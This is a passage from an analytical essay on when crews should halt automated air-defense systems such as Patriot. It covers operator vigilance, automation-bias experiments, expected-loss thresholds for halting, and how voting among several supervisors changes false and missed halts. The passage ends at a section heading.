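A better solution is a standing halt that a crew can lift quickly for one target. The Army eventually built one for Patriot, called Weapon Safe, to replace the practice of keeping launchers on standby. According to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), it has the same effect as standby, but operators have to explicitly consent to each engagement. As with the Aegis key, a false halt does little harm if the crew can lift it within a second or two.

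A paper from JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated military research center that specializes in air power, takes a similar view of approval and veto. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* prefers "management by consent," in which a person approves each action, to "management by exception," in which a person steps in only when something looks wrong. It argues that giving consent keeps the operator engaged. It exempts situations where almost no time remains, which are the ones that matter most for many air defenses.

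### Watching Patriot for 24 hours

All of these timings are for an operator who is alert and understands the display when the target appears. Hawley's work on Patriot gives good reasons to doubt that operators will be so prepared. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment when their job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." That summer and fall, Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory read the investigations of the 2003 shootdowns, interviewed people who knew the system, and watched crews train and operate it.

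People are bad at watching for rare events. Automation gives Patriot operators less to do but more indications to monitor, and sustained attention is tiring. When something unusual happens, operators who have only been watching notice it more slowly than those who have been doing the work themselves. They then need time to work out what is happening in the air battle before they can decide anything. In an engagement that allows 10 seconds, catching up may take all the time they have.

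Crews also trusted the system too much. According to Hawley, a series of tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but operator training and procedures did not cover this. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 encouraged a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. An operator trained that way has little reason to use a veto, even if the button is convenient.

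Patriot crews also became less skilled after the 1991 war. The Army trained them less and assigned less experienced people, although the system was becoming more complicated. Training focused on fixed drills, which prepared crews for routine engagements but not for the unusual ones in which a person is supposed to overrule the computer. Hawley writes in Armed Forces Journal that operators need several years of full-time work just to become competent, and that the Army's personnel system usually moves them on too soon.

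He concludes that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. This conflicts with a common assumption in policy debates, that a weapon is under human supervision as long as somebody sits at the console with a working override.

Hawley's evidence has limits. It comes mainly from close study of two shootdowns and of later tests, with no comparison group, and a shootdown that an alert crew prevents may leave no record. His team also recommended more of the training and design work that specialists like him provide. But he had described the main risks in an unpublished paper in 1992, and a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003.

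Hawley also does not think that people should always have more direct control over firing. When many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who distrust the automation may restrain it so much that they can't keep up. The same crew might therefore fail to halt the system when necessary during a quiet period and do harm by halting it during a raid.

### Experiments on approving and vetoing

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports an MIT experiment that compared operators who had to give each order to fire with operators who could only veto firing. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones attacking a list of targets. Nine were Air Force officers or in officer training. After at least 90 minutes of training, each participant did two 30-minute sessions, one with more frequent changes of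 plan.

Three people used each of four versions of the software. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired by themselves, and a box appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand so the operator could veto the action. In the other three versions, the operator had to order the drone to arm and fire.

The people with the veto kept their drones waiting less than any other group. In the busier session they also scored higher than those whose software predicted busy periods and recommended changes (p = 0.032), though not significantly higher than the other two groups. But they mistakenly destroyed more friendly targets. Both effects are to be expected, because a veto saves time on every correct shot but lets through any wrong shot the operator overlooks. However, each group had only three people, so one careless participant could have produced much of the difference. These operators also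 had up to 30 seconds for each veto, far longer than many air defense crews get.

Larger experiments have tested how far people defer to a computer that helps them identify aircraft. The largest, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten aircraft in partly obscured pictures.

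After giving an answer, most participants received advice from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right in some rounds and wrong in others, at random. Some participants read that the adviser had been tested extensively, and others that it was still being tested.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, while those who know more understand its limits. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

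These differences are modest, and changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, since the advice could be right. The task was also easier than supervising Patriot, because participants looked at the aircraft and made up their own minds before they got the computer's advice. A Patriot operator often sees the computer's classification first and has to find a reason to doubt it.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis uses only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

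| Result in the easier rounds with AI advice | West Point cadets | Young, university-educated public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Recorded as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets were about half as likely as the public to follow the AI into a mistake, and the gap remained after adjusting for age, sex, background in AI and performance in the practice rounds. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while this made almost no difference to the public. These results offer some hope that training can produce better supervisors, but the experiment can't separate the effect of West Point's training from the kind of people who go there.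 The three years between the two surveys may also have mattered, since AI became much more familiar in that time.

The figure for rejecting correct advice probably overstates the problem. It is based on 516 rounds, which is about the total number of easier rounds in which the 236 cadets received AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. Only about half of the advice was correct, so the figure, taken literally, would mean that cadets rejected almost nine in ten pieces of good advice. That is hard to believe of people who got 77% of their practice rounds right.

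Better evidence of reluctance to follow AI comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel that used a replica of a real AI system that recommends targets for attack (abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. There was no sign that participants deferred too much to the AI.

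The Australian Army Research Centre ran realistic simulations in which participants had to make moral decisions about lethal force. It similarly found that people may sometimes give no weight to an AI aid's data.

These results don't apply directly to air defense, because the Israeli participants were deciding whether to attack, and a strike can usually wait. If an Iron Dome operator hesitates over a real rocket, the rocket may become a leaker, a weapon that gets past the defense. But an operator who believes a missile is about to hit may be much readier to accept the computer's assessment than someone choosing targets for a strike. The Israeli finding that more information reduces reluctance is probably the most useful for air defense, but an operator with 10 seconds can't read much.

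### Why combat crews may behave differently

None of the large experiments tested the most important mistake in automatic mode, a failure to act in which the supervisor doesn't stop a system that is about to fire by itself. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of this limitation. Their participants could err by following bad advice, but not by failing to act when the computer gave no warning.

The experiments were also short. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and every round had an aircraft to identify, so it could hardly measure the boredom that worried Vane. A Patriot crew may go months without a real target and then see several in a minute.

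The computer's error rate was also unrealistic. About half of its advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong, whereas a fielded air defense system is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people wrongly trust automation more often when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If that holds for air defense, laboratory tasks may underestimate how likely a combat crew would be to accept one of the system's rare mistakes.

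Other differences could make real crews better than survey participants. Crews work in teams, have far more training and can talk to headquarters. They also know that people may die if they are wrong, which no experiment can reproduce. Fear might sharpen their judgment or ruin it, and a survey with small rewards can't show which.

Heavy workload is easier to reproduce in a laboratory, and even there many people can fail to keep up. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) describes an experiment in which volunteers classified objects using details such as speed, altitude, weapons and identification response. The experimenters varied the workload and discarded data from anyone who completed less than 55% of the tasks, which left 18 of 28 participants. Some of the other ten may have lost interest, but accuracy rates based only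 on the people who kept up probably overstate how well an air defense crew would do, because a crew's results include those of its slowest members.

Army trials come closer to combat because they use soldiers and real equipment. After 2003, the Army revised Patriot's software to correct many of the faults behind the shootdowns, and a unit trained with the new version until the summer of 2006 and then tested it. Hawley reports that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent. The unit's training had gone badly, so the results may reflect poor training as much as the limits of human supervision. But units in the field had similar weaknesses. After a later trial, the Pentagon's director of operational testing found that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

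The 2006 trial also tested a larger team. The Army had concluded that two people in a van could no longer run Patriot engagements adequately, so it added a fire coordination center to the battalion's command post, modeled on the room from which an Aegis cruiser's crew directs combat. A larger team might be more likely to notice that a supposed missile is really a jet. Hawley made it a condition that the center also prove it could make these decisions in time.

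## When a halt does more harm than good

An alert crew with time to act still has to decide how sure it must be of a mistake before it halts the system. It will let missiles through if it halts at every doubt, and let the system hit friendly aircraft if it waits for certainty. The best threshold lies between these extremes and depends on how much harm each error would do.

### The break-even probability

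Let q be the probability that the system is about to hit the wrong target, C the loss if it does, and H the loss from halting a system that is working. A crew that lets the system fire has an expected loss of qC. A crew that halts it has an expected loss of (1 − q)H, because the halt does harm only if the system was right. Halting is better when

qC > (1 − q)H

which rearranges to

q > H/(H + C)

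The threshold on the right-hand side is 50% if the two errors are equally harmful. It falls toward zero as a wrong shot becomes more harmful, and rises toward 100% as a wrong halt becomes more harmful.

The rule also applies outside weapons. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived a version for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* describes the threshold as the probability of disease at which the doctor is indifferent between treating and not treating. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses the same formula to decide which cyberattack warnings to investigate. If missing an attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

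An older version comes from signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit it to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox in 1954. Applied to a halt, and counting only the costs of errors, it reads

halt when L > ((1 − p)/p) × (H/C)

Here p is the share of similar engagements that turn out to be wrong, estimated before the crew looks at this one. L is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the evidence is if the target is wrong than if it is right. The two rules are equivalent, but this version separates what the crew knew beforehand from what it sees on the screen.

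Signal detection theory also separates the quality of the evidence from the choice of threshold. In an example from Swets and colleagues, doctors who follow up every mammogram that suggests at least a 5% chance of cancer find 80 of 100 cancers and alarm 20 of 100 healthy women. If they lower the threshold to 2%, they find 95 cancers but alarm 50 healthy women. Lowering the threshold for a halt similarly means fewer missed halts but more false ones, and the crew needs better evidence to reduce both errors.

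### A raid with invented numbers

In an example with invented numbers, a crew is about to use an offensive weapon to strike a depot that will still be there tomorrow. A delay does 1 unit of harm and a wrong strike does 99, so the crew should halt if the chance of a mistake is above 1%.

Now suppose that ten missiles are heading for a town, and each one that gets through kills five people. If the defense intercepts 90% of them, one gets through and five people die. If the crew halts the defense, all ten get through and kill 50, so H is 45 deaths. The threshold is 45/195, or 23%, if the defense might mistakenly shoot down an airliner with 150 people aboard, and 45/47, or 96%, if it might mistakenly shoot down a two-seat fighter.

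On a quiet day, the chance of such a raid during the halt may be only 1%. H is then 0.45, and the airliner threshold falls to 0.3%.

| Situation | H | C | Halt if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike that can wait | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Raid under way, possible airliner | 45 | 150 | 23% |
| Raid under way, possible two-seat fighter | 45 | 2 | 96% |
| One missile on its way, possible airliner | 4.5 | 150 | 3% |
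| One missile on its way, possible two-seat fighter | 4.5 | 2 | 69% |
| 1% chance of a raid, possible airliner | 0.45 | 150 | 0.3% |
| 1% chance of a raid, possible two-seat fighter | 0.45 | 2 | 18% |

The threshold for halting the same battery with the same software ranges from 0.3% to 96%, depending on the situation. During the raid, the inversion claim is right for both kinds of aircraft, because the battery's thresholds of 23% and 96% are far above the strike's 1%. On a quiet day near an air route, the claim is wrong, and the crew should need less evidence to halt the battery than to halt the strike.

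A defense should be harder to halt than an offensive weapon exactly when its H/C is larger. For the strike, H/C is 1/99. If an airliner is at risk, halting the defense must therefore cause at least 1.5 expected deaths to justify the higher threshold, which requires at least a 3.4% chance of the ten-missile raid. If only the fighter is at risk, a chance of about 1 in 2,200 is enough. So whether an attack is under way and what the battery might hit by mistake matter more than whether the weapon is called defensive.

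A high threshold means that whoever halts the system should be very sure. It doesn't follow that several people should have to agree.

The threshold also has to change with the situation. *Removable Defects* (2026), a paper on when automated systems should act and when they should refer decisions upward, calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant." It argues that a system is badly built if nobody can adjust its threshold as the stakes change. People easily forget to make this adjustment, as they did with HIV tests. According to Swets and colleagues, manufacturers chose the tests' thresholds for screening donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood, and the thresholds stayed the same when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. An armed force would make a similar mistake if it wrote a halt rule for heavy raids and kept it through months of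 quiet.

### Few missiles, many friendly aircraft

To use the threshold, the crew also needs an estimate of q to compare with it. That estimate depends heavily on base rates, meaning how common real missiles and friendly aircraft are before anyone looks at a particular track.

During 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense. The Board describes this as a ratio of friendly to enemy of 4,000 to 1. With about 60 batteries deployed, they may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so an error that was extremely unlikely in any one observation could still be likely over the month.

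Suppose, for simplicity, that the system had one chance per sortie to mistake the aircraft for a missile. If it made this mistake once in 10,000 sorties, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and q would be 31% for a typical report. If it made the mistake once in 1,000 sorties, it would report 41 false missiles, and q would be 82%.

In fact, Patriot fired at nine missiles and two coalition aircraft, so 18% of its 11 engagements were against the wrong target. That is well above the invented example's 3% threshold for one missile and a possible airliner, but well below its 69% threshold for a possible fighter. Eleven engagements are too few to give a reliable rate, and the real H may have been much higher than 4.5, since the coalition was worried about chemical warheads. But the comparison suggests that a poor identification record doesn't automatically justify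 switching a defense off.

Base rates also affect the reliability of warnings that a halt is needed. Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, describes an imaginary cargo scanner that catches 90 of 100 bombs and wrongly flags 500 of 10,000 harmless items. Only 90 of its 590 alarms, about 15%, are real, even though both rates look good.

A device with the same error rates could warn an air defense crew of a wrong target. If 2% of engagements are wrong, about 27% of its warnings will be correct. That is just above the 23% airliner threshold during the ten-missile raid, so the crew should halt at each warning, even though nearly three-quarters of the halts will be false. A high share of false halts therefore doesn't prove that a system is too easy to halt. However, Cazares notes that operators who get too many false alarms start to ignore them or turn the equipment off.

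It is easy to count the chance of an attack twice. Suppose that in a given hour the raid has a 1% chance of happening and the system has a 0.5% chance of mistaking an airliner for one. Before anything appears, q is 0.5% and the threshold is 0.3%, which justifies a standing halt for that hour. Once the system reports missiles, the chance that they are real is two in three. Now q is 33%, H is the full 45 and the threshold is 23%. The crew should still halt, but the 0.3% threshold no longer applies, because the report has raised the chance of a raid.

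Kaivanto and Steel (2019), writing about how far moral values should affect the evidence that scientists demand, argue from signal detection theory that nobody can set an evidence threshold properly without base rates. A commander therefore needs to consider how often detected objects turn out to be airliners or missiles, as well as how terrible it would be to hit an airliner or leave a town undefended.

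### Narrower halts, shorter halts and checks

The formula assumes that a halt does no harm if the system was wrong. That is true if the supposed raid is really an airliner and nothing else is coming. If the raid and the airliner are both real, a halt that stops every shot loses 45 lives whether or not the system was wrong. The crew should then halt only if q is above H/C, which is 30% for the airliner. For the fighter, H/C is more than 100%, so a total halt is never worthwhile.

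Halting fire on a single track avoids most of this harm. If the crew holds fire only on the doubtful track, it risks one extra missile getting through, so H is 4.5 and the airliner threshold falls to 3%. Patriot's "engage hold" order applies to one target, which is a good reason to make it easier to use than an order that stops the whole battery from firing.

A short halt also does less harm than a long one. Suppose the 90% interception rate comes from two shots at each missile, each with a 68% chance of success. If a halt prevents the first shot at each of the ten missiles, about two extra missiles get through. H is then about 11 deaths instead of 45, and the airliner threshold is 7%.

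The crew can also use the pause to check the target. Pauker and Kassirer use two thresholds because a doctor can treat, withhold treatment or order a test first. For an air defense crew, the test might be a radio call or a second look from another radar. If a single track has a 10% chance of being the airliner, the expected loss is 15 deaths from firing at once and about 4 from holding fire. Checking first reduces it to about 1, provided the crew can get a reliable answer and still have its second chance to shoot.

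This works only if there is time for two shots. In the earlier example, the ship had time for only one shot at the supersonic missile, so a long check would let the missile through.

A second check can be very effective when the first produces many false alarms. In Cazares's cargo example, a slower, more expensive scanner examines the 590 items the first one flagged. It raises the share of alarms that are real from 15% to 81% and misses two of the 90 bombs.

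The Defense Science Board wanted changes to Patriot that would help its crews make such checks. It judged that Patriot's reliance on automation suited heavy missile attacks but not the conditions of 2003. It recommended more operator oversight and control, better identification of aircraft, and safe return routes for them, but it did not recommend leaving Patriot switched off.

### Uncertain odds and missing costs

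Crews rarely know q to within a few percentage points. q rises when the sky is crowded and when identification equipment fails. The Defense Science Board found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly in 2003, as it had in many exercises. A raid makes a halt more dangerous, but it may also raise q and make a wrong shot more likely, because friendly fighters take off to meet it and wreckage appears on radar.

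Uncertainty about q, the chance of a mistaken hit during the raid, affects the decision to halt only when the plausible range includes the threshold. If the crew thinks the chance of hitting a fighter is between 5% and 50%, it should let the system fire, because even 50% is far below the 96% threshold. If the aircraft at risk is an airliner, the threshold is 23%, so the same range doesn't settle whether to halt.

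The weapon's own confidence is a poor guide to q, since a computer that has mistaken a jet for a missile may still report high confidence. *Removable Defects* cites a mathematical result that when a decision-making system is limited in what it can represent, its own confidence is not the best basis for deciding when to stop it. The check should come from a source separate from the weapon's own estimate.

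If nobody sets a threshold for halting, operators will choose their own. In the 1970s, the US Air Force took 149 pieces of metal to 17 bases and asked technicians to find cracks. Swets and colleagues report that some technicians raised almost no false alarms, while others flagged nearly every uncracked piece. Air defense crews train together and follow common procedures, so they may vary less, but they could still disagree widely about when a rule such as "halt if in serious doubt" applies.

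Interceptors also run out, so firing at one missile can leave the crew with nothing for the next. *Russian strikes kill 20, exposing Ukraine's air-defense shortage* (Ogirenko and Smilianets, 2026) reports Ukraine's pleas for more of the interceptors that can stop ballistic missiles. Ukraine's stock of interceptors was also low later that month, when Russia killed six people in its largest ballistic missile attack on Kyiv of the war, as described in *Six dead as Kyiv battered by largest ballistic missile attack of war* (Knox, 2026).

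Suppose the battery has only ten interceptors left, and there is a 50% chance of a second ten-missile raid on a denser district, where each missile that gets through would kill eight people. Saving the interceptors would prevent 36 deaths on average, while using them now would prevent 45. H is only the difference, 9 deaths, and the airliner threshold falls from 23% to about 6%. If the second raid were certain, saving the interceptors would prevent 72 deaths, and the crew should hold fire even if it knew the first ten missiles were real.

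This is a serious objection to treating every unfired interceptor as a loss, but a weaker argument for making defenses easy to halt, because commanders can save interceptors without halting the system by telling it which places to protect first.

Falling debris usually does less harm. AP's *Saudi civil defense says falling debris from intercepted Houthi drone kills 1* (2026) reports one death and two injuries, and Gulf Times' *Three injured by falling debris after interception operations* (2026) describes a similar event in Qatar. Interceptors can also do damage themselves. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026) examined video and photographs of an explosion that damaged homes in Bahrain in March 2026. They concluded, with moderate to high confidence, that a US-operated Patriot interceptor passed overhead and exploded at low altitude, causing most of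 the damage.

If debris from each successful interception in the example killed 0.1 people on the ground, H would fall from 45 to about 44 and the thresholds would barely change. But a small drone that got through might also kill only 0.1 people on average. Halting the defense over a city would then cause no extra deaths on average, because the debris would kill as many people as the drone. Debris therefore matters most when the incoming weapon is weak and the area below is crowded.

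A wrong shot can also widen a war, especially if it hits a neutral country's aircraft. Suppose shooting down the fighter adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a war that kills 100,000 people. That adds 100 expected deaths to C, and the fighter threshold during the raid drops from 96% to 31%. Leakers can widen a war too, since a government will be under pressure to retaliate if 50 people die in one of its towns. If the halt adds the same risk, H rises to 145 and the threshold rises to 59%. These estimates are too rough to decide a case alone, but leaving escalation out amounts to assuming it adds no expected deaths.

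Finally, halting an offensive weapon can cost lives, as when artillery is protecting a trapped platoon. Suppose the fire will probably save six soldiers, but the shells may be about to hit a house with ten people in it. The threshold for halting is 6/16, or 38%. The gunners should need more evidence to stop than a Patriot crew that might be about to hit an airliner during a raid. An armed force that made all defenses harder to halt than all offensive weapons would wrongly make the artillery easier to stop than the Patriot.

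### Deaths caused and deaths allowed

The calculations so far treat all deaths as equally bad. Many people would object that a crew kills the passengers if it shoots down an airliner, but only allows the enemy's missiles to kill people in the town if it halts the defense.

The philosopher Philippa Foot argued in 1967 that the duty not to harm people is generally stronger than the duty to help them. If so, deaths caused by firing should count for more than deaths that firing would have prevented. James Rachels disagreed in 1975, using the example of two men who each want a young cousin dead for an inheritance. One drowns the child in the bath, while the other finds the child drowning and watches. Rachels thought they behaved equally badly, so the difference between killing and letting die could not matter in itself. A common reply is that both men's motives are so wicked that they hide a difference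 that would show up in other cases.

The formula can include either view. If one death caused by firing counts as much as k deaths allowed by halting, the threshold becomes H/(H + kC). During the raid, the airliner threshold is 23% if k is 1, 9% if k is 3, and 3% if k is 10. For the fighter, the threshold is still 69% if k is 10. The moral dispute therefore matters much more when the battery might hit an airliner than when it might hit a small military aircraft.

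An absolute rule against any risk of killing innocent people would make k infinite and the threshold zero. Since q is never zero, no crew could ever fire. Most people who think killing is worse than letting die don't want such a rule. They accept that ambulances drive fast, for example, although this occasionally kills a pedestrian.

Whether a halt kills people or lets them die is also debatable. In his work on withdrawing aid, Jeff McMahan compares a firefighter who moves a safety net to catch two other people with an enemy who pulls the net away. Someone falls to the ground in both cases, but the firefighter withdraws their own protection, while the enemy removes protection that someone else provided. By that reasoning, a crew that halts its own battery lets people die, while a hacker who halts it kills them. A general who orders an ally's battery to hold fire is harder to classify.

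Whether the crew acts or does nothing can't matter much morally. If the crew does nothing, the weapon fires in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode. So if doing nothing were always the lesser wrong, the crew could change how wrong the same deaths were by choosing a different mode beforehand.

Responsibility for the deaths counts both for and against a halt. The attacker kills the people in the town, so their deaths seem less the crew's fault. But the crew's job is to protect that town, and some residents may have stayed because they relied on the battery. Airline passengers have no such claim to the crew's protection, though they have a strong claim not to be shot down by the crew.

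Someone who gives the town double weight for this reason, and triple weight to deaths caused by firing, has an airliner threshold of 17%, not far from the 23% of someone who weights all deaths equally.

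## How many people must agree to a halt, and what happens after it

An armed force that wants its crews to be very sure before they halt a defense could require more people to agree, reserve the decision for a higher rank, demand more evidence, or delay the halt by a few seconds. All of these procedures make a halt harder to trigger, but they fail in different ways.

A senior officer at headquarters may know about a friendly flight that the crew doesn't, but is farther from the radar picture and may be busy with another battery. A rule about evidence, such as "halt only if a second radar disagrees," takes no extra time if the evidence is already on the screen. But it forbids a halt when an operator has a good reason that nobody foresaw. A delay before the halt takes effect lets someone who pressed the wrong button cancel the mistake. In the earlier ship example, though, the crew had only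 2 seconds to veto an automatic shot, so a 2-second delay would make the veto useless. A hinged cover over the button would prevent most slips and take less time.

Requiring more people to agree to a halt is easier to analyze, because engineers have long used voting to decide when industrial plants should shut down. They want shutdown to be easier or harder depending on whether the machine has a safe state.

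### Whether a missile defense has a safe state

The emergency stop on a factory machine is about as easy to trigger as a halt can be. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for these devices, requires that a single human action trigger the stop, at any time and in every operating mode. The machine then stays stopped until someone deliberately resets it. Designers must also ensure that the decision to press the button "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects," so that a worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a lathe can press it without weighing the consequences.

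Nobody could meet that last requirement for a Patriot battery during a raid, when the effects of stopping may include dozens of deaths. But the standard exempts machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and it forbids a stop that impairs other protective functions, such as fire suppression. A missile defense under attack is more like fire suppression than like the lathe, because stopping it can leave people unprotected.

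In the late nineteenth century, railway engineers worked out fail-safe design, in which a machine goes to its safe state when something breaks. According to IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems*, they designed signals to show "stop" rather than "proceed" if a wire broke or a relay failed. This design suits trains because a train can usually stand still without harming anyone.

The safest response to a fault in an airliner's automatic landing system changes as the plane descends. Seconds from landing, the plane can't simply stop, so the system needs to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working despite a fault. Law Insider's *Fail-operational flight control system definition* requires such a system to complete the landing automatically after a failure below the "alert height." Above that height, the crew would normally respond to the same failure by abandoning the approach and climbing away.

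A missile defense changes in a similar way. In peacetime it has a safe state, because halting it harms nobody when nothing is incoming. Under attack it has no safe state, because halting it exposes the town and letting a faulty system fire endangers aircraft.

Some of Patriot's equipment can already keep running in battle despite faults that would normally shut it down. A truck-mounted power plant called EPP III supplies the battery's radar and control station, according to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a U.S. Army field manual. Its generator normally shuts down when a fault could damage it. The technical manual *TM 9-6115-669-13&P* describes a "Battle Short" setting that keeps the generator running despite problems with its oil pressure, temperature or voltage. The control station normally turns the setting on automatically during phases when the power supply must be especially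 reliable. *Battle Short Mode of Operation*, a training text for fire control technicians, describes a similar switch, usually used only in battle, that keeps an overheating computer running.

These overrides bypass only some safeguards. An overload still shuts the generator down in Battle Short. The Patriot missile is fail-safe even in combat, since a malfunction at any step of its arming sequence prevents the rocket motor from igniting. That makes sense because a battery can fire another missile if one fails, but it can't guide any of them without power for its radar.

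By analogy with aircraft, a defense that has to keep working under attack needs a second way to defend the town, rather than a stop button that is hard to press. The better that second way is, the easier it can be to halt the first. A fail-operational landing system keeps working after a fault because spare channels take over from the faulty one. Pilots can disconnect an airliner's autopilot with a single press, which is safe because they can then fly the plane themselves.

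### Three supervisors and three voting rules

Engineers choose how many sensors must agree before an industrial plant shuts down. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) describes "one-out-of-two" voting, in which either of two devices can shut the plant down alone. This reduces missed shutdowns, but either device can also cause a needless one. PTQ (2024), a trade journal for refiners, recommends two-out-of-three voting for plants that want to limit both errors.

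IEC 61511, the international standard for such shutdown systems, requires designers to specify a rate of needless shutdowns. But Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, complains that safety engineers are often preoccupied with missed shutdowns and unfamiliar with the rate of needless ones. This focus is understandable in a refinery, where a needless shutdown mostly costs money, but people can die if a missile defense is shut down needlessly.

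The same arithmetic applies to people. Suppose three supervisors watch a defense. Each wrongly calls for a halt in a fraction f of the engagements where the system is right, and correctly calls for one in a fraction d of those where it is wrong. The table shows the results for f = 1% and d = 80% if the supervisors judge independently.

| Votes needed | False halts | Result | Missed halts | Result |
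|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 − (1 − f)³ | 3.0% | (1 − d)³ | 0.8% |
| Any two | 3f²(1 − f) + f³ | 0.03% | (1 − d)³ + 3d(1 − d)² | 10.4% |
| All three | f³ | 0.0001% | 1 − d³ | 48.8% |

If two of the three supervisors must vote for a halt, a false halt happens when exactly two wrongly vote to halt, which can occur in three ways, or when all three do. A missed halt happens when none or only one of them notices the problem.

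Requiring two votes to halt instead of one cuts false halts by a factor of 100 and multiplies missed halts by 13. Whether that is better depends on how much harm each error does. In the earlier example of a ten-missile raid, a false halt leads to 45 deaths, and a wrong shot may kill 150 people on an airliner. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases, errors about halting cause an average of 1.3 deaths per raid when any one supervisor can halt, 0.3 when two must agree, and 1.5 when all three must. On a quiet day, with a 1% chance of a raid, the figures are 0.04, 0.3 and 1.5.

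The inversion claim holds for voting during this raid but not on the quiet day. Even during the raid, requiring two votes to halt is better than requiring one only if the system is wrong in less than about 8% of cases. Patriot's error rate in the 2003 Iraq war was 18%, and at that rate any one supervisor should be able to halt the battery, even with ten missiles on the way.

An armed force could instead leave the halt to one supervisor and require more certainty before halting. If judgments follow the bell curves that signal detection theory usually assumes, a single supervisor strict enough to halt wrongly in only 0.03% of cases would miss about 60% of the wrong targets, compared with 10.4% for two-out-of-three voting. Voting is much better because the extra people add evidence, but only if they judge independently.

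### Shared mistakes and late votes

Three people in the same control room look at displays fed by the same radar and computer. If the computer labels a friendly jet as a missile, all three see a missile. The crew of USS Gettysburg shared a faulty picture like this when the cruiser fired at US Navy jets in 2024.

Engineers call this a common cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, analyze such failures by their root causes and by the coupling factors that expose several components to the same cause. In the control room, the root cause might be a software error, and the coupling factor is the shared display. Engineers often estimate the effect with a beta-factor model, which assumes that some share of failures affects every component at once.

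The table shows the effect in a simple model where the three supervisors all give the same answer in 10% of cases and judge independently in the rest. In its last column, the supervisors are independent again, but each vote for a needed halt has only a 50% chance of arriving in time.

| Votes needed | False halts, 10% shared | Missed halts, 10% shared | Missed halts, half the votes late |
|---|---|---|---|
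| Any one | 2.8% | 2.7% | 21.6% |
| Any two | 0.13% | 11.4% | 64.8% |
| All three | 0.10% | 45.9% | 93.6% |

A small amount of sharing makes false halts about 1,000 times as common if all three must agree, and more than triples missed halts if any one can halt. The safety company exida describes the same pattern for pairs of sensors, where shared failures weaken the protection that engineers chose the arrangement to provide and can slightly improve the other kind. If the supervisors always gave the same answer, all three rules would produce 1% false halts and 20% missed halts, the same as a single supervisor.

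A second vote is therefore most useful when it comes from someone with different information, such as the crew of a radar aircraft or a controller who knows the flight plans. A third person at the next console adds much less. People also influence one another in ways that sensors don't. For example, a junior operator who hears the senior officer say "missile" may stop looking for signs of a jet.

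Late votes further strengthen the case against unanimity. If two people must agree and half the votes come too late, the crew misses nearly two-thirds of the needed halts. Having supervisors vote at the same time is quicker than asking them in turn, but someone still has to be at each console. Patriot's control station has two operators, but the U.S. Army lets units combine target identification and fire control in a single position during light to moderate combat. A voting rule designed for a full crew could leave a smaller one unable to halt the system.

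### Halts that the enemy causes

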